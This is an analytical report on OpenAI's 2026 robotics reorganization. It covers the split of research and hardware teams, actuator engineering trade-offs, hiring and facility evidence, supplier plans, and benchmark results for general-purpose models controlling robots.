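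Adcock gave further reasons in an April 2026 interview, Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. He said Figure's own team had been "running circles around OpenAI" and was "better about testing on the robots", and that OpenAI had begun to show interest in robotics itself. 钛媒体 also attributes to him, without giving a source, a sharper criticism from March 2026 that OpenAI could not manage the daily and weekly presence that physical hardware needs and preferred simulation. In the April interview, Adcock compares how well the two teams tested but not how often OpenAI's people worked with a robot in person, so the March remark is best treated as unconfirmed.

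Only some of these reasons, such as the remark about testing, apply to the division between Chen and Brockman. If Figure's models improved because the people training them kept watching them fail on real robots, OpenAI's researchers need the same access to robots. But OpenAI is its own supplier, so it doesn't need to worry about a supplier learning its secrets, and the falling price of language models is hardly a reason to keep its engineers and researchers together.

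### How the body changes the data

小波 set out the technical reasons in September, when OpenAI still had a robotics team and was advertising for people to design custom actuators. The force a joint can produce in a short burst limits how fast a policy can move the arm. Slack between the gear teeth adds errors of about a millimeter at the fingertips. How easily a joint gives way when pushed, called backdrivability, affects what happens when the hand touches a table. Motors lose performance as they heat up, so a policy that works well at first may stop working well after two hours of continuous use. The camera's position and frame rate limit what visual information the model gets.

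A robot's mechanical quirks end up in its training data. A policy trained on an arm with a lot of slack in its gears may learn to approach objects slowly and push a little further than seems necessary, because that worked in the recordings. If the engineers then fit tighter gears, the policy will still push too far, and the better arm may perform worse than the old one until they retrain the policy.

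小波 argues that researchers who cannot change the body have to train the model to compensate for the body's faults, whereas a team that controls both can also change the body so that the next model has less to learn. The article concludes that whoever defines the body largely determines what is in the dataset.

OpenAI's job advertisements pointed to a large model for planning, with a fast layer of control software beneath it. In September it was unclear whether the company would train the two together, which might let the control software adjust its behavior to the task. Joint training now looks harder to organize, because the researchers who would train the planning model are under Chen and the control engineers, if OpenAI counted them as "applied robotics", are under Brockman.

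### A redesigned gripper

A small hardware change shows where the division could cause trouble. OpenAI's early interest in robots reportedly included work in data centers, so suppose the robot's job is to plug network cables into servers. The engineers replace its gripper's two hard fingers with soft-padded ones that are two centimeters longer, and they move the wrist camera to make room for a bigger motor.

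The extra length is easy to handle because the software can add a fixed correction to every movement. The camera is a bigger problem because all the old recordings show the cable from an angle the robot no longer has. The soft pads cause the least obvious trouble, because they let the plug tilt and it sometimes reaches the socket crooked. The old hard fingers held the plug straight, so the recordings contain almost no crooked plugs and the policy has never learned to straighten one.

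On a single team, a researcher might see the first tilted plug the day the engineers fit the new gripper. She could suggest cutting a groove into the pads to hold the cable straight. Someone could print a pair of grooved pads that afternoon, and by evening the team would have a fair idea whether to change the gripper or record several hundred insertions with tilted plugs.

Under the November arrangement, the problem would appear first in Brockman's organization. An engineer there would see the robot miss sockets and have to work out whether the pads, the camera or the model was at fault. According to 小波, OpenAI was hiring field engineers for its data-collection stations to fix faults and report recurring ones to the development team, but the robot's developers are now in two organizations. If the engineer suspected the model, the report would have to go to Chen's researchers, who would want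 video and joint readings from the failed attempts. If nobody had kept them, the engineers would have to repeat the test. By the time the researchers asked for grooved pads, the engineers might have ordered a few hundred smooth ones for a deadline the researchers don't share.

Making new recordings might be the quickest part. If OpenAI had 2,000 hours of recordings and needed to replace a tenth of them, 20 stations each producing ten usable hours a day could do it in one day. Finding the cause, getting the two organizations to agree on a remedy and fitting the new gripper to 20 stations would probably take longer. A single week's delay would do little harm, but a new hand may go through dozens of such changes before its design settles, and 30 consecutive week-long delays would take up more than half a year.

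The division does the most harm at this early stage, when the body changes often and nobody yet knows whether a given fault lies in the body or the AI. It matters less once the design is fixed, because the researchers can then train the AI for a single body. Before the reorganization, 钛媒体 suggested that OpenAI's robots were mainly for recording data, since the advertisements mentioned no production volume, date or price. If that was right, Applied is an odd place for the engineers, because the main users of their machines would be Chen's researchers.

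### Data from the factory floor

Tedrake's remark about factory data, which O'Shei paraphrases from Fortune, extends the argument from the laboratory to factories. Internet videos may show thousands of factories, but they will not show how a particular worn fixture holds a slightly bent part, or how hard a robot has to press to seat that part properly.

Figure, for example, had a small batch of its robots working at BMW every day for six months. Adcock told Sourcery that the company then rethought how it brought its software and AI to market, which led to Helix 2, the second version of its model. He also said that the first Figure robot ran for about an hour before a fault, that the second had about one fault a day, and that the whole fleet of the third now has one a week. This improvement is consistent with the claim that working closely with the hardware helps, but most companies' third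 robot is more reliable than their first, and Adcock's numbers do not show how much of the improvement came from better motors and how much from better AI.

Applied may find it easier to get such data from customers, but it does not train the main models. Someone in Applied would have to negotiate the right to record in a customer's factory and to train on the recordings, and would need to know beforehand which measurements the researchers want. If the contract covered video but omitted force readings from the joints, six months of work could be much less useful.

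OpenAI could avoid some of this by using its robots in its own data centers first. It would then own the robot, the task and the recordings, a combination that 小波 considers very hard to get through a partnership. The researchers would still depend on the engineers to log the right data, but no customer could refuse permission.

### One company, two divisions

The easiest objection is that OpenAI is still one company. Figure depended on an outside supplier, and Adcock complained to Sourcery that a customer at "the mercy of some vendor" may be unable to understand, test or repair the supplier's code. OpenAI's engineers can presumably ask a colleague about theirs. The two groups can share a laboratory, read the same logs and meet every morning. Many companies build good products this way. Apple, for example, has long kept hardware and software engineering in separate divisions.

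This seems right as far as it goes, and it weakens Figure's case as a precedent. Apple's divisions, though, work on products that the whole company depends on, so a dispute about the next phone quickly reaches someone senior who cares about it. At OpenAI, a dispute about finger pads would compete with ChatGPT for leaders' attention. If one person at OpenAI has authority over both the gripper and the training plan, that would remove most of the difficulty, regardless of the organization chart.

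Adcock also has a financial interest in this argument. Sourcery gives Figure's valuation as $39 billion, and its investors paid partly for the claim that Figure's AI belongs with its robots. If he ended Figure's partnership with OpenAI mainly because OpenAI was becoming a competitor, he would have good reason to talk about engineering principles instead. His statements leave this possible, since he named OpenAI's interest in robotics as one of his reasons. He also agrees with Altman about which half of the work is harder, since he called humanoids "an intelligence problem" rather than a manufacturing one in the interview.

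The most serious objection is that the models have changed. When Figure left, OpenAI's models helped a robot talk and interpret a scene, while faster models moved its limbs. Astra can specify the movements itself, even for the cheap painting arm that Williams describes. If Shi is right about OpenAI's thinking, the company may expect its models to adapt to a new gripper as a person adapts to unfamiliar tongs. Dealing with the crooked plug would then take a few attempts and perhaps a sentence of instruction, but no new recordings.

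Other companies are betting on adaptable models too. *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra, contrasts Figure with Physical Intelligence, a startup whose model is meant to run many types of robot. Skild, which also makes robot AI without building complete robots, reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million in ten months, according to 钛媒体. But in April 2026 Skild bought the robotics division of Zebra Technologies, which came with customers and robots already in use, so it apparently saw some value in having its own machines.

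How much an adaptable model helps depends on the task. In an experiment that 小波 cites, Astra picked up and placed blocks in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded in only 2 of 20 with a puzzle that required precise contact and insertion. Plugging in a cable is much more like the puzzle. Mistakes in painting are also easier to fix, since the model can look at a poor picture and try again, whereas a bent connector may have to be replaced. For now, then, Astra reduces the need for joint design most in tasks where the body mattered least. Separating Chen's researchers from Brockman's engineers still hinders work that needs precise contact, though it will probably delay the robot by months rather than make it fail.

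### The stake in 1X

OpenAI might also get a robot body through 1X. Its startup fund led a $23.5 million funding round for 1X in 2023 and is still a shareholder, 钛媒体 reports. 1X promotes its humanoid, NEO, partly by citing a custom OpenAI model. In December 2025, 1X agreed to supply up to 10,000 NEOs between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT. If those robots go to work, 1X could have the kind of factory data Tedrake describes well before OpenAI does.

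Buying robots from 1X would spare OpenAI the cost of manufacturing, but it would make integrating the body and the AI harder. An OpenAI researcher who wanted a groove in the finger pads would have to persuade another company, with its own customers and deadlines. Owning shares in 1X does not by itself entitle OpenAI to 1X's recordings or designs. 1X would also have reason to be cautious, because Altman's long-term aim of a personal robot for everyone overlaps with 1X's plans for NEO in the home. 钛媒体 notes that 1X now faces the choice Figure faced, between using OpenAI's model and relying on its own. OpenAI could resolve these problems by buying 1X outright, but it would then have to decide whether to put a second group of hardware engineers under Chen or Brockman.

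## What hardware OpenAI has been building, and whether the work continues

If OpenAI does not get a robot body from 1X or another manufacturer, it has to finish its own. OpenAI has confirmed that it is developing a humanoid, that it was hiring people to design actuators, and that it wants American suppliers for robot parts. Journalists have reported two sites, a laboratory in San Francisco and a much larger building across the bay in Richmond. Commentators can only infer what OpenAI plans to do with the robot. Some think it is a prototype for a product, while others think it is mainly a machine for recording training data. OpenAI was still advertising for engineers to do the hardware work after 13 November, which is the clearest sign that the work continued, but fairly weak evidence.

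### A team for a custom robot

Guy Hoffman, a professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at Cornell, read OpenAI's 27 robotics job advertisements for Business Insider and concluded that the company was assembling a team to design a custom robot, 钛媒体 reports. Some of the advertisements mentioned laser rangefinders and batteries, which Hoffman took as a hint that the robot would be mobile and cable-free, though he could not tell whether it would have wheels or legs. Altman has talked about a humanoid, but that doesn't quite settle the question, because a humanoid upper body can also be mounted on a wheeled base.

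Hoffman saw few electronics jobs and took this as a sign that OpenAI would buy its cameras, microphones and lidar units (which measure distance with laser light) ready-made. He is probably right about those parts, but OpenAI seems to be designing its own touch sensors. In August, OpenAI (2026) advertised for a mechanical engineer to design "novel tactile, proprioceptive and force sensor solutions". Proprioceptive sensors measure the position and load of the robot's own joints. Unlike an ordinary camera, which can work on many robots with little change, a touch sensor has to fit a particular fingertip.

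The mix of jobs supports Hoffman's main conclusion. In mid-August, a search of OpenAI's careers page returned 23 robotics jobs, and ten were for designing or building the robot's body. Three of the ten were for actuators. Another was for "soft goods", meaning fabric and padding, which an arm bolted to a bench would hardly need. OpenAI may be planning a body that people will touch, or the fabric may be meant to hold touch sensors.

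Six more jobs concerned training data, including *Robotics Software Engineer*, which involved expanding data collection and testing across different kinds of robot. The remaining seven covered other software, parts, stock, safety and contracts. OpenAI also advertised for a technician to "build prototypes" (*Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics*). So OpenAI has confirmed that it was making prototypes, but has not confirmed how many it had or whether any could walk.

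### From 27 jobs to 15

The 15 open jobs in David Schnurr's reply on X and the 27 in September come from different kinds of count, so the difference may not mean a sharp drop.

| When in 2026 | Robotics jobs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May | 11 | Business Insider's count, cited by 凤凰网 |
| 31 May | 19 | Jobs that Altman announced, according to 宋 |
| Mid-August | 23 of 734 | Careers page, search for "robot" |
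| 19 September | 27 | Careers page, search for "robotics", by 小波 |
| Mid-November | 15 of more than 800 | Schnurr's post, cited by 钟 |

The August and September figures come from nearly the same search, so the rise between them is probably real. Searches like this also return jobs outside the robotics team, such as one for a lawyer in the legal department.

Schnurr did not explain his count. He was defending OpenAI's robotics research, so he may have left out some hardware jobs. OpenAI may also have dropped the word "robotics" from jobs it had just moved to Applied. Even if he used the same search as 小波, the fall from 27 to 15 could equally be the result of autumn hiring or of cuts, because a job disappears from the page whether OpenAI fills it or cancels it.

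In August, three job titles on OpenAI's careers page began with "Actuator". A stored copy of the full list of 801 jobs, from September or October, has none. The copy is more likely from late October, because 小波 still found the design jobs on 19 September. If so, OpenAI filled or withdrew these jobs before it broke up the robotics team, and their absence doesn't show how the reorganization affected the work.

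OpenAI had not stopped hiring for actuators altogether. On 14 November, 凤凰网 checked the careers page and found jobs for onboard computing, control software, motors and actuators. A day later, 宋 reported that a robotics job with a salary of up to $485,000 was still listed. If OpenAI had decided to abandon its robot, it would probably take the listings down eventually, but perhaps not within two days, so a count of the listings in early 2027 would be better evidence.

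### Why a company designs its own actuators

A robot maker can buy finished actuators. Each of them is a compromise between strength and sensitivity, however, and the manufacturer has already chosen the compromise. Two formulas describe most of it:

Output torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

Motor inertia felt at the joint = motor inertia × (gear ratio)²

Torque is turning force, measured in newton meters (N·m). With a gear ratio of 10:1, the motor turns ten times for each turn of the joint. Efficiency is the share of the motor's power that gets through the gears. The rest is lost, mainly to friction. Inertia, measured in kg·m², is how strongly an object resists changes in its rotation speed.

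The second formula multiplies by the ratio twice. When somebody pushes the robot's hand, the joint speeds up. At 10:1, the motor has to speed up ten times as much, which takes ten times the torque. The gears then multiply that torque by ten at the joint, so the person feels a hundred times the motor's inertia.

This example compares a 10:1 gearbox with a 100:1 gearbox on the same motor, which produces 2 N·m and has an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m². The numbers are round and illustrative, not OpenAI's. The last three rows assume a weightless arm half a meter long and a motor speed of 3,000 rpm.

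| | 10:1 gearbox | 100:1 gearbox |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90% | 70% |
| Torque at the joint | 18 N·m | 140 N·m |
| Motor inertia felt at the joint | 0.01 kg·m² | 1 kg·m² |
| Load the hand can hold up | 3.7 kg | 28.5 kg |
| Extra mass felt at the hand | 0.04 kg | 4 kg |
| Joint speed, turns per minute | 300 | 30 |

Compared with the 10:1 gearbox, the 100:1 gearbox makes the joint nearly eight times as strong but multiplies the motor's inertia at the joint by a hundred. When the hand bumps into a table, the motor adds 4 kg to the moving mass through the 100:1 gearbox, compared with about 40 g through the 10:1 gearbox. The control loop cannot compensate for that extra mass in the first instant of contact, so a robot with the 100:1 gearbox can lift a heavy box but is more likely to bend a connector. Friction in the gears also masks light forces at the motor, so the robot usually needs a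 separate sensor to detect them.

The alternative is a stronger motor with a low gear ratio. To get 140 N·m through the 10:1 gearbox, the motor would have to produce 15.6 N·m, nearly eight times as much as before. Such a motor is usually heavier, and the shoulder has to carry the elbow's weight. Running more current through the small motor helps only briefly, because torque rises roughly in proportion to the current, while heat in the windings rises with the square of the current. Doubling the torque therefore produces about four times the heat.

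This is why a company might want its own motor and gears. According to 小波, OpenAI's advertisement for an actuator designer listed torque density (torque for a given weight or size), efficiency, inertia, backdrivability, reliability and cost among the properties to balance. OpenAI advertised separately for specialists in electromagnetic design and gears. A good motor design raises the torque without adding much weight, and good gears lose less of that torque. The best balance also differs between joints, since a knee has to hold up the whole robot while a wrist mostly needs to be light and gentle.

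Testing is one part of the high cost. OpenAI advertised for an *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure* to run the electrical side of a "growing dyno lab". A dynamometer, or dyno, runs an actuator against a second motor that resists it, while instruments record torque, speed, temperature, vibration and electrical power. Efficiency is the mechanical power out divided by the electrical power in, and a run of many hours shows how quickly the actuator heats up and wears.

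The same measurements would be useful to OpenAI's researchers. A policy trained with too little friction in a simulated joint learns movements that fail on the real robot, and 钛媒体 reports that OpenAI was also hiring an engineer to make its simulations more realistic. The people doing this work are presumably under Chen, while the dyno lab probably went to Brockman with the hardware engineers.

The actuators' progress is harder to establish. 钛媒体 reports that OpenAI designed its own motor, but the job advertisements show only that the company wanted people to design one. Teal's *Actuator Design Engineer*, a copy of the May advertisement, describes work from early architecture to prototype validation for "future robotic platforms". If OpenAI was still hiring an actuator designer in late May, its own actuators may not be ready for the demonstration Altman hopes to give in 2027, and the robot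 shown could use bought ones. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* extends the work "through production readiness", so the company at least planned to go beyond a demonstration.

OpenAI's May advertisement, *Actuator Design Engineer* (2026), lists the job under Research. Three days after OpenAI posted it, Altman wrote in his hiring post that the robotics program depended on designing the hardware and the machine learning together, according to 秦盛 (2026), in *OpenAI官宣进军机器人赛道*. The listing suggests that OpenAI counted motor design as research in May, and in November it moved that work out of Research. However, a department on a job advertisement does not prove who managed whom, and the Journal had reported that robotics answered directly to Altman. OpenAI has not explained the change.

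### The laboratory in San Francisco

OpenAI was already recording data on arms it had bought from Franka while it looked for people to design a robot. The laboratory shares a building with the company's finance team, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, which reproduces part of Business Insider's January report. 凤凰网 adds that the laboratory also had a machine resembling a humanoid at the time, but that the staff did most of their recording with the arms.

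Accounts differ on how many people work at the laboratory. 钛媒体 writes that the number of contract workers grew from about 100 to more than four times that, which would mean over 400. Briefly says the laboratory employed around 100 data collectors in January 2026. Gizmochina gives the same figure and adds at least a dozen robotics engineers. Gizmochina and 凤凰网 both say the laboratory grew fourfold, to about 100 data collectors, so 钛媒体 most likely mistook the final figure for the starting one. The laboratory may have added people since January, but no one has published a later count.

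If 100 people each recorded five usable hours a day, the laboratory would collect 500 hours daily. Unitree used about 2,500 hours of recordings from real robots for one of its published models, 凤凰网 reports, and OpenAI would match that in five days. Five hours may be a generous estimate, because operators drop things and arms break down. The controllers are probably not the main limit on recording, since 钛媒体 puts the price of a GELLO, a controller designed at the University of California, Berkeley, at under $300.

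OpenAI's job advertisements confirm that it wanted to run the work on an industrial scale. Its *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* refers to robotic stations and "a large managed workforce". According to 小波, the manager was to track task times, each operator's output and station idle time, much as a factory manager would. This is slightly at odds with TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026), in which unnamed sources called the robotics work exploratory and not central to the company's mission. But that was in January, before Altman's hiring post, and a company can also spend a lot on exploratory work.

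OpenAI has not said what the reorganization means for the laboratory. The laboratory's existing recordings will keep much of their value only as long as somebody wants to train a policy for similar arms. Its operators and stations are more flexible, since they could test general-purpose models and also make recordings on OpenAI's own robot once it exists.

### The building in Richmond

OpenAI plans to put the second laboratory in Richmond, California, where an OpenAI company leased a warehouse on 9 March 2026, according to 钛媒体, which cites property records. The building is 202,000 square feet. If OpenAI used half of it for recording stations of 200 square feet each, about 500 would fit, far more than 100 people working in three shifts could use.

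钛媒体 emphasizes the building's electricity supply, which exceeds 14,000 amps, and compares the building to a small data center. It believes OpenAI plans to put graphics processors next to the robots and train policies on the recordings there.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because 14,000 amps would power relatively few processors. The power depends on the voltage. At 480 volts in three phases, a common industrial supply, 14,000 amps would come to about 11.6 megawatts, and at 208 volts to about 5. If each processor needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, 11.6 megawatts would run fewer than 8,000 of them. Figure has arranged to use up to 100,000. OpenAI could process video or train a modest robot policy in Richmond, but it is unlikely to choose the building for training a large model.

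The building's high-capacity electrical supply may predate OpenAI's lease. The previous tenant, Moxion Power, which went bankrupt in 2024, made portable batteries and would have needed a lot of electricity to charge and test them. The supply would also suit a dyno lab or a workshop, so it is poor evidence for any one use.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has started work in Richmond. In August, five months after the lease, all 23 robotics jobs on its careers page were in San Francisco, and 钛媒体 found the same of the 27 jobs listed in October. OpenAI's *Operations Program Manager* job listing mentions "data collection facilities" in the plural, which might include Richmond or might mean several rooms in San Francisco. OpenAI has said nothing public about the building since the reorganization. Robotics jobs located in Richmond would be better evidence of work there than an OpenAI sign on the door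 next spring, because a company usually can't leave a lease at once.

### Motors and gears from American factories

The best documented part of OpenAI's hardware work is its request to American manufacturers, which OpenAI's *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026) announced on 15 January. The accompanying *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the robot parts, which include actuators, motors, gearboxes, precision bearings, permanent magnets and power electronics (the circuits that control the current to the motors).

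The list also includes strain wave gears, which have a thin, flexible toothed ring that bends as it turns. They fit a high gear ratio into a small space with very little slack, so they suit a robot's wrist or elbow, but they have the same high inertia as the 100:1 gearbox in the example above. OpenAI also asked for ordinary gearboxes, so it may have wanted different gears for different joints, or it may not yet have decided which to use.

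OpenAI asked only for parts and modules for robotics, while for consumer devices it also asked for final assembly, testing and packaging. In January the company was apparently not yet looking for anyone to build complete robots, although the document's general aims include final assembly in the United States over the next ten years. The request does not say how much OpenAI intends to spend, as Bloomberg noted, and does not commit it to buying anything.

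Initial proposals were due in June 2026. OpenAI is due to select suppliers in March 2027 and begin joint planning with them in April, though it expected some partnerships to start earlier. A factory chosen in March could hardly supply many parts for a robot shown that same year, so the first prototypes presumably depend on existing suppliers and small workshops. The request for proposals is for later robots, made in larger numbers.

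No one has reported that OpenAI canceled the request for proposals or changed its dates after 13 November. The reorganization may not have affected it, because a single hardware supply chain team receives all proposals for robots, consumer devices and data centers. For the same reason, the selection of suppliers in March won't by itself show that the robot work continues. If OpenAI announces suppliers for chillers and displays but none for actuators, the robot work in Applied is probably in trouble. A contract for gears would be much stronger evidence of continued work than any job advertisement, because OpenAI would have to pay to break it.

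### A robot for sale or a machine for recording data

Robots meant for customers and robots meant for recording both need motors, sensors and maintenance staff, so much of the evidence fits either purpose. The disagreement is about which purpose explains the most expensive parts of the work.

The main evidence that OpenAI is working toward a product is that it has advertised jobs a laboratory would not need. OpenAI's *Supply Chain Lead, Robotics*, an advertisement from 2025, asked for a manufacturing strategy that would follow the company's "broader product roadmap" and take parts from early prototypes to large-scale production. OpenAI's *Supply Chain Manager, Material and Partner Management* mentions "production ramps". OpenAI's *Technical Commodity Manager* says "We're a growing hardware company." 小波 reports that this last advertisement also described a progression from research to new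 product introduction to high-volume manufacturing.

小波 found two more jobs that suggest OpenAI intends its robots for use outside its own laboratory. The lead safety engineer was to handle regulatory strategy as well as design safety, and the advertisement for a commercial lawyer referred to commercializing robots. OpenAI would need safety rules for robots in its own laboratory, but regulatory strategy matters much more for robots used in someone else's workplace.

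Job advertisements are weak evidence that a product is coming, however. A recruiter who wants an experienced purchasing manager has good reason to promise that the prototype will become a product, and OpenAI had been making that promise since 2025 without naming a product.

钛媒体 calls the robots walking servers because it sees them mainly as recording machines. On this view, a better actuator is worth its cost because it makes cleaner recordings. A joint that yields to a light touch lets the operator guide a plug into a socket gently, and the recording captures that movement. The article also suggests that OpenAI counts its output in recorded hours, which would explain why the advertisements set no production target. A year earlier, Urwin (2025) had made the milder claim, in *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era*, that robots could supply real-time data for OpenAI's models.

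The missing production target is weak support, because companies seldom put one in a job advertisement, especially for an unannounced product. The argument about actuators is stronger, but it also suggests a product. If OpenAI only wanted recordings of arms, it could keep using Franka arms indefinitely. The main reason to record on a body of its own design is that it expects to use that body, or a similar one, for real work later. That work could be in its own data centers, in which case OpenAI would need many robots without selling any.

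The data reading therefore fits 2026 fairly well, and the product reading fits what OpenAI was planning. Most of the machines in daily use were for recording, while a growing share of the new staff was there to design hardware that a factory could make. If this is right, OpenAI will probably use its first humanoids in its own buildings, where they can fail without injuring a customer, and it can put off deciding whether to sell them.

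The November reorganization makes that decision more pressing for the engineers. As long as OpenAI believed it needed huge numbers of recordings, their robot was worth building even if nobody bought one. If a general-purpose model needs far fewer recordings, OpenAI needs another reason to build the robot, and in Applied that reason is probably to sell it as a product.

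## Whether a general model can run a robot, and what hardware it would still need

GPT-6 Astra can control a simulated robot without any recordings of that robot, and on one broad test it completed more tasks than the best policy built for robots. OpenAI's reason for the reorganization is sound to that extent. But Astra takes many seconds to choose a movement and is poor at precise work, so a robot using it would still need most of what the engineers in Applied build.

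### Astra on 120 simulated tasks

The main evidence is *Astranomy*, a study that Yang, Khetan and Zhang of Nvidia published in October 2026. They had Astra control a simulated robot on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tasks with written instructions, such as putting blocks in a bin or stacking them in a given order. Yang, Dagli and colleagues, who describe the test in *RoboLab* (2026), built it from scenes unlike those used to train the robot-control policies, so a policy can't succeed just by repeating familiar movements. It has to recognize objects, understand how they relate and follow a procedure.

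The researchers tried Astra in three roles, according to Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). In direct control, Astra chose the robot's movements itself. As an agent, it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which kept a history of the robot's actions and let the model check the results. In the third role, it supervised a specialized policy. Direct control succeeded in 66.3% of attempts and the agent in 74.8%, compared with 51.0% for the best specialized policy on the same test.

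The history probably helps most after a mistake. If the gripper closes beside a block, an agent can record the miss and approach from another side, whereas a model without a history may repeat the same grasp. The agent also did about as well with vague instructions as with standard ones, which would be useful in a robot that takes instructions from non-engineers.

Nvidia develops its own robot policies, so it had little reason to overstate Astra's performance. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), from another group, reports a lower figure of 57.1% on the same 120 tasks with the standard budget for each attempt, and 69.2% with ten times the budget. Even the lower result beat all nine specialized models in the comparison, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which reached 28.0%. The two groups' results for the same model on the same test differed by nine points, so a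 gap of that size between two models would be weak evidence that one is better.

Some comparisons also give Astra more chances. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra succeeded in all 20 of its attempts at four RoboLab tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in none. However, the researchers let Astra repeat attempts and set a standard limit of 180 decisions, which they raised to 500 in two cases. At the speed Nvidia measured, 180 decisions would take 56 minutes.

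### A delay of 18.56 seconds

In direct control, each call to Astra took 18.56 seconds on average, 凤凰网 reports. In that time, a part on a conveyor belt moving at 0.25 meters a second travels 4.64 meters, and a control loop running 500 times a second completes 9,280 cycles. A person walking at 1.4 meters a second covers about 26 meters, so someone who was outside the room when Astra's last picture was taken could be next to the robot when it moves.

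None of this lowers the score if the simulator pauses during each call. A simulator advances only when a program tells it to. The program sends Astra a picture of the scene and waits. When the answer arrives 18 seconds later, the belt has not moved and the cup is still balanced on the edge of the table, so the robot carries out a movement that still fits the scene. The program then advances the simulation a little and sends the next picture. A success rate obtained this way measures how often Astra's decisions were right, but not whether they would have come in time.

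On a real robot, the delay does little harm as long as nothing else moves, which is one reason painting makes a good demonstration. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests on a real two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software, although the team had to adjust the set-up for the delay. Each attempt cost about $5. When Astra could only pick from ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at the easier test, so its new ability to specify positions itself seems to matter a good deal.

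Faster computing alone won't be enough for a moving belt. The robot has 0.04 seconds to react before the part moves one centimeter, and Astra's average call takes 464 times as long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The same improvement would cut Astra's average call to 7.4 seconds at best, and the part would still travel nearly two meters in that time.

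A more promising method is to call the model less often. Nvidia's ASPIRE system has a model write the robot's control program, then records what the robot recognized through its cameras, where it tried to grasp, the path it took and any collisions. If the attempt fails, the model uses this record to find and correct the faulty step. ASPIRE saves working methods in a library for later tasks. With Astra writing the code, ASPIRE succeeded in 99% of attempts at the 80 simulated tasks of a benchmark called LIBERO-Pro, according to ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026).

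A finished program can react as fast as the robot's own computer allows, because it doesn't have to wait for Astra between movements. It can also track a part on a belt, since the belt's speed is predictable. If something happens that the program doesn't cover, such as a part arriving upside down, the robot has to wait for Astra again.

### The price of a finished task

The agent's better success rate is expensive. Each successful attempt used about 30.9 million tokens (the small pieces of text and images that a model processes), at an estimated cost of $36.40. That is $1.18 per million tokens, far below the $8 that Anthropic charges for a million tokens of input to Fable 5.2, probably because the agent sent the same history again with every call, and AI companies usually bill repeated input at a discount. An agent with a shorter memory might be much cheaper.

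The cost of a completed task may also be higher than $36.40. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones and the average leaves them out, each success costs 36.40 ÷ 0.748, or about $49. The same money would hire a worker at $30 an hour for more than an hour and a half, which makes it expensive for a task as simple as putting blocks in a bin. OpenAI would pay less than its customers do for the same computing, but it would still be using processors that could serve other users.

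### Scores from different tests

Anthropic's evidence comes from RoboDojo, a benchmark designed to test robot policies in simulation and on real robots (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *RoboDojo*, 2026). DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2* reports that it has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, all using two arms. On RoboDojo Sim, the simulated part, Claude Fable 5.2 had an average success rate of 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran all three with the same test software.

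These results are barely comparable with Nvidia's, because RoboLab-120 and RoboDojo Sim use different tasks and the researchers gave the model different tools and limits. A combined list would rank Astra, at 74.8%, above Fable 5.2, at 64.9%, but Fable scored more than twice as high as Astra when Anthropic ran both models on the same test. Astra's own score was 36.5 points lower in Anthropic's run of RoboDojo Sim than with direct control on RoboLab-120.

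Even on RoboDojo Sim alone, Astra's score depends on who runs the test. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, reports an average of 22.5%, about seven points lower than Anthropic's result but still higher than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard. An engineer can learn more from the results for separate skills, shown here next to those of the two best specialized policies, than from the average.

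| Success on RoboDojo Sim | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |

Astra generalized much better to new situations, but the specialized policies succeeded at least four times as often in precise work. None of the three would be useful in a factory at these success rates. But Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.5, averaged only 0.9% in the same study, so it would be rash to treat 4% as a limit of general-purpose models.

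### Results with GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a stronger version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, four days after Fortune reported the reorganization. The new model ranked first in an index of robot benchmarks, ahead of Fable 5.2 and every dedicated robot policy, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The index had shown no measurable progress in precision tasks from August 2025 to August 2026. Over the next three months, the leader's odds of success on those tasks rose 21-fold.

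Playground, which evaluates robot models, believes that AI companies have started to fine-tune their general-purpose models for robots. Models that write better code usually control robots better too, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher in the index than its coding results predict. That makes its odds of beating a rival on the same benchmark about nine times the predicted odds. The public results do not establish the cause. If Playground is right, part of the new Astra's skill comes from robot training, and OpenAI has more use for its laboratory and its engineers' robots than one would expect with a general-purpose model.

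Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the test closest to OpenAI's plans. It gives models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model gets five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 final attempts and Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at adding on an abacus, playing a melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives by conveyor.

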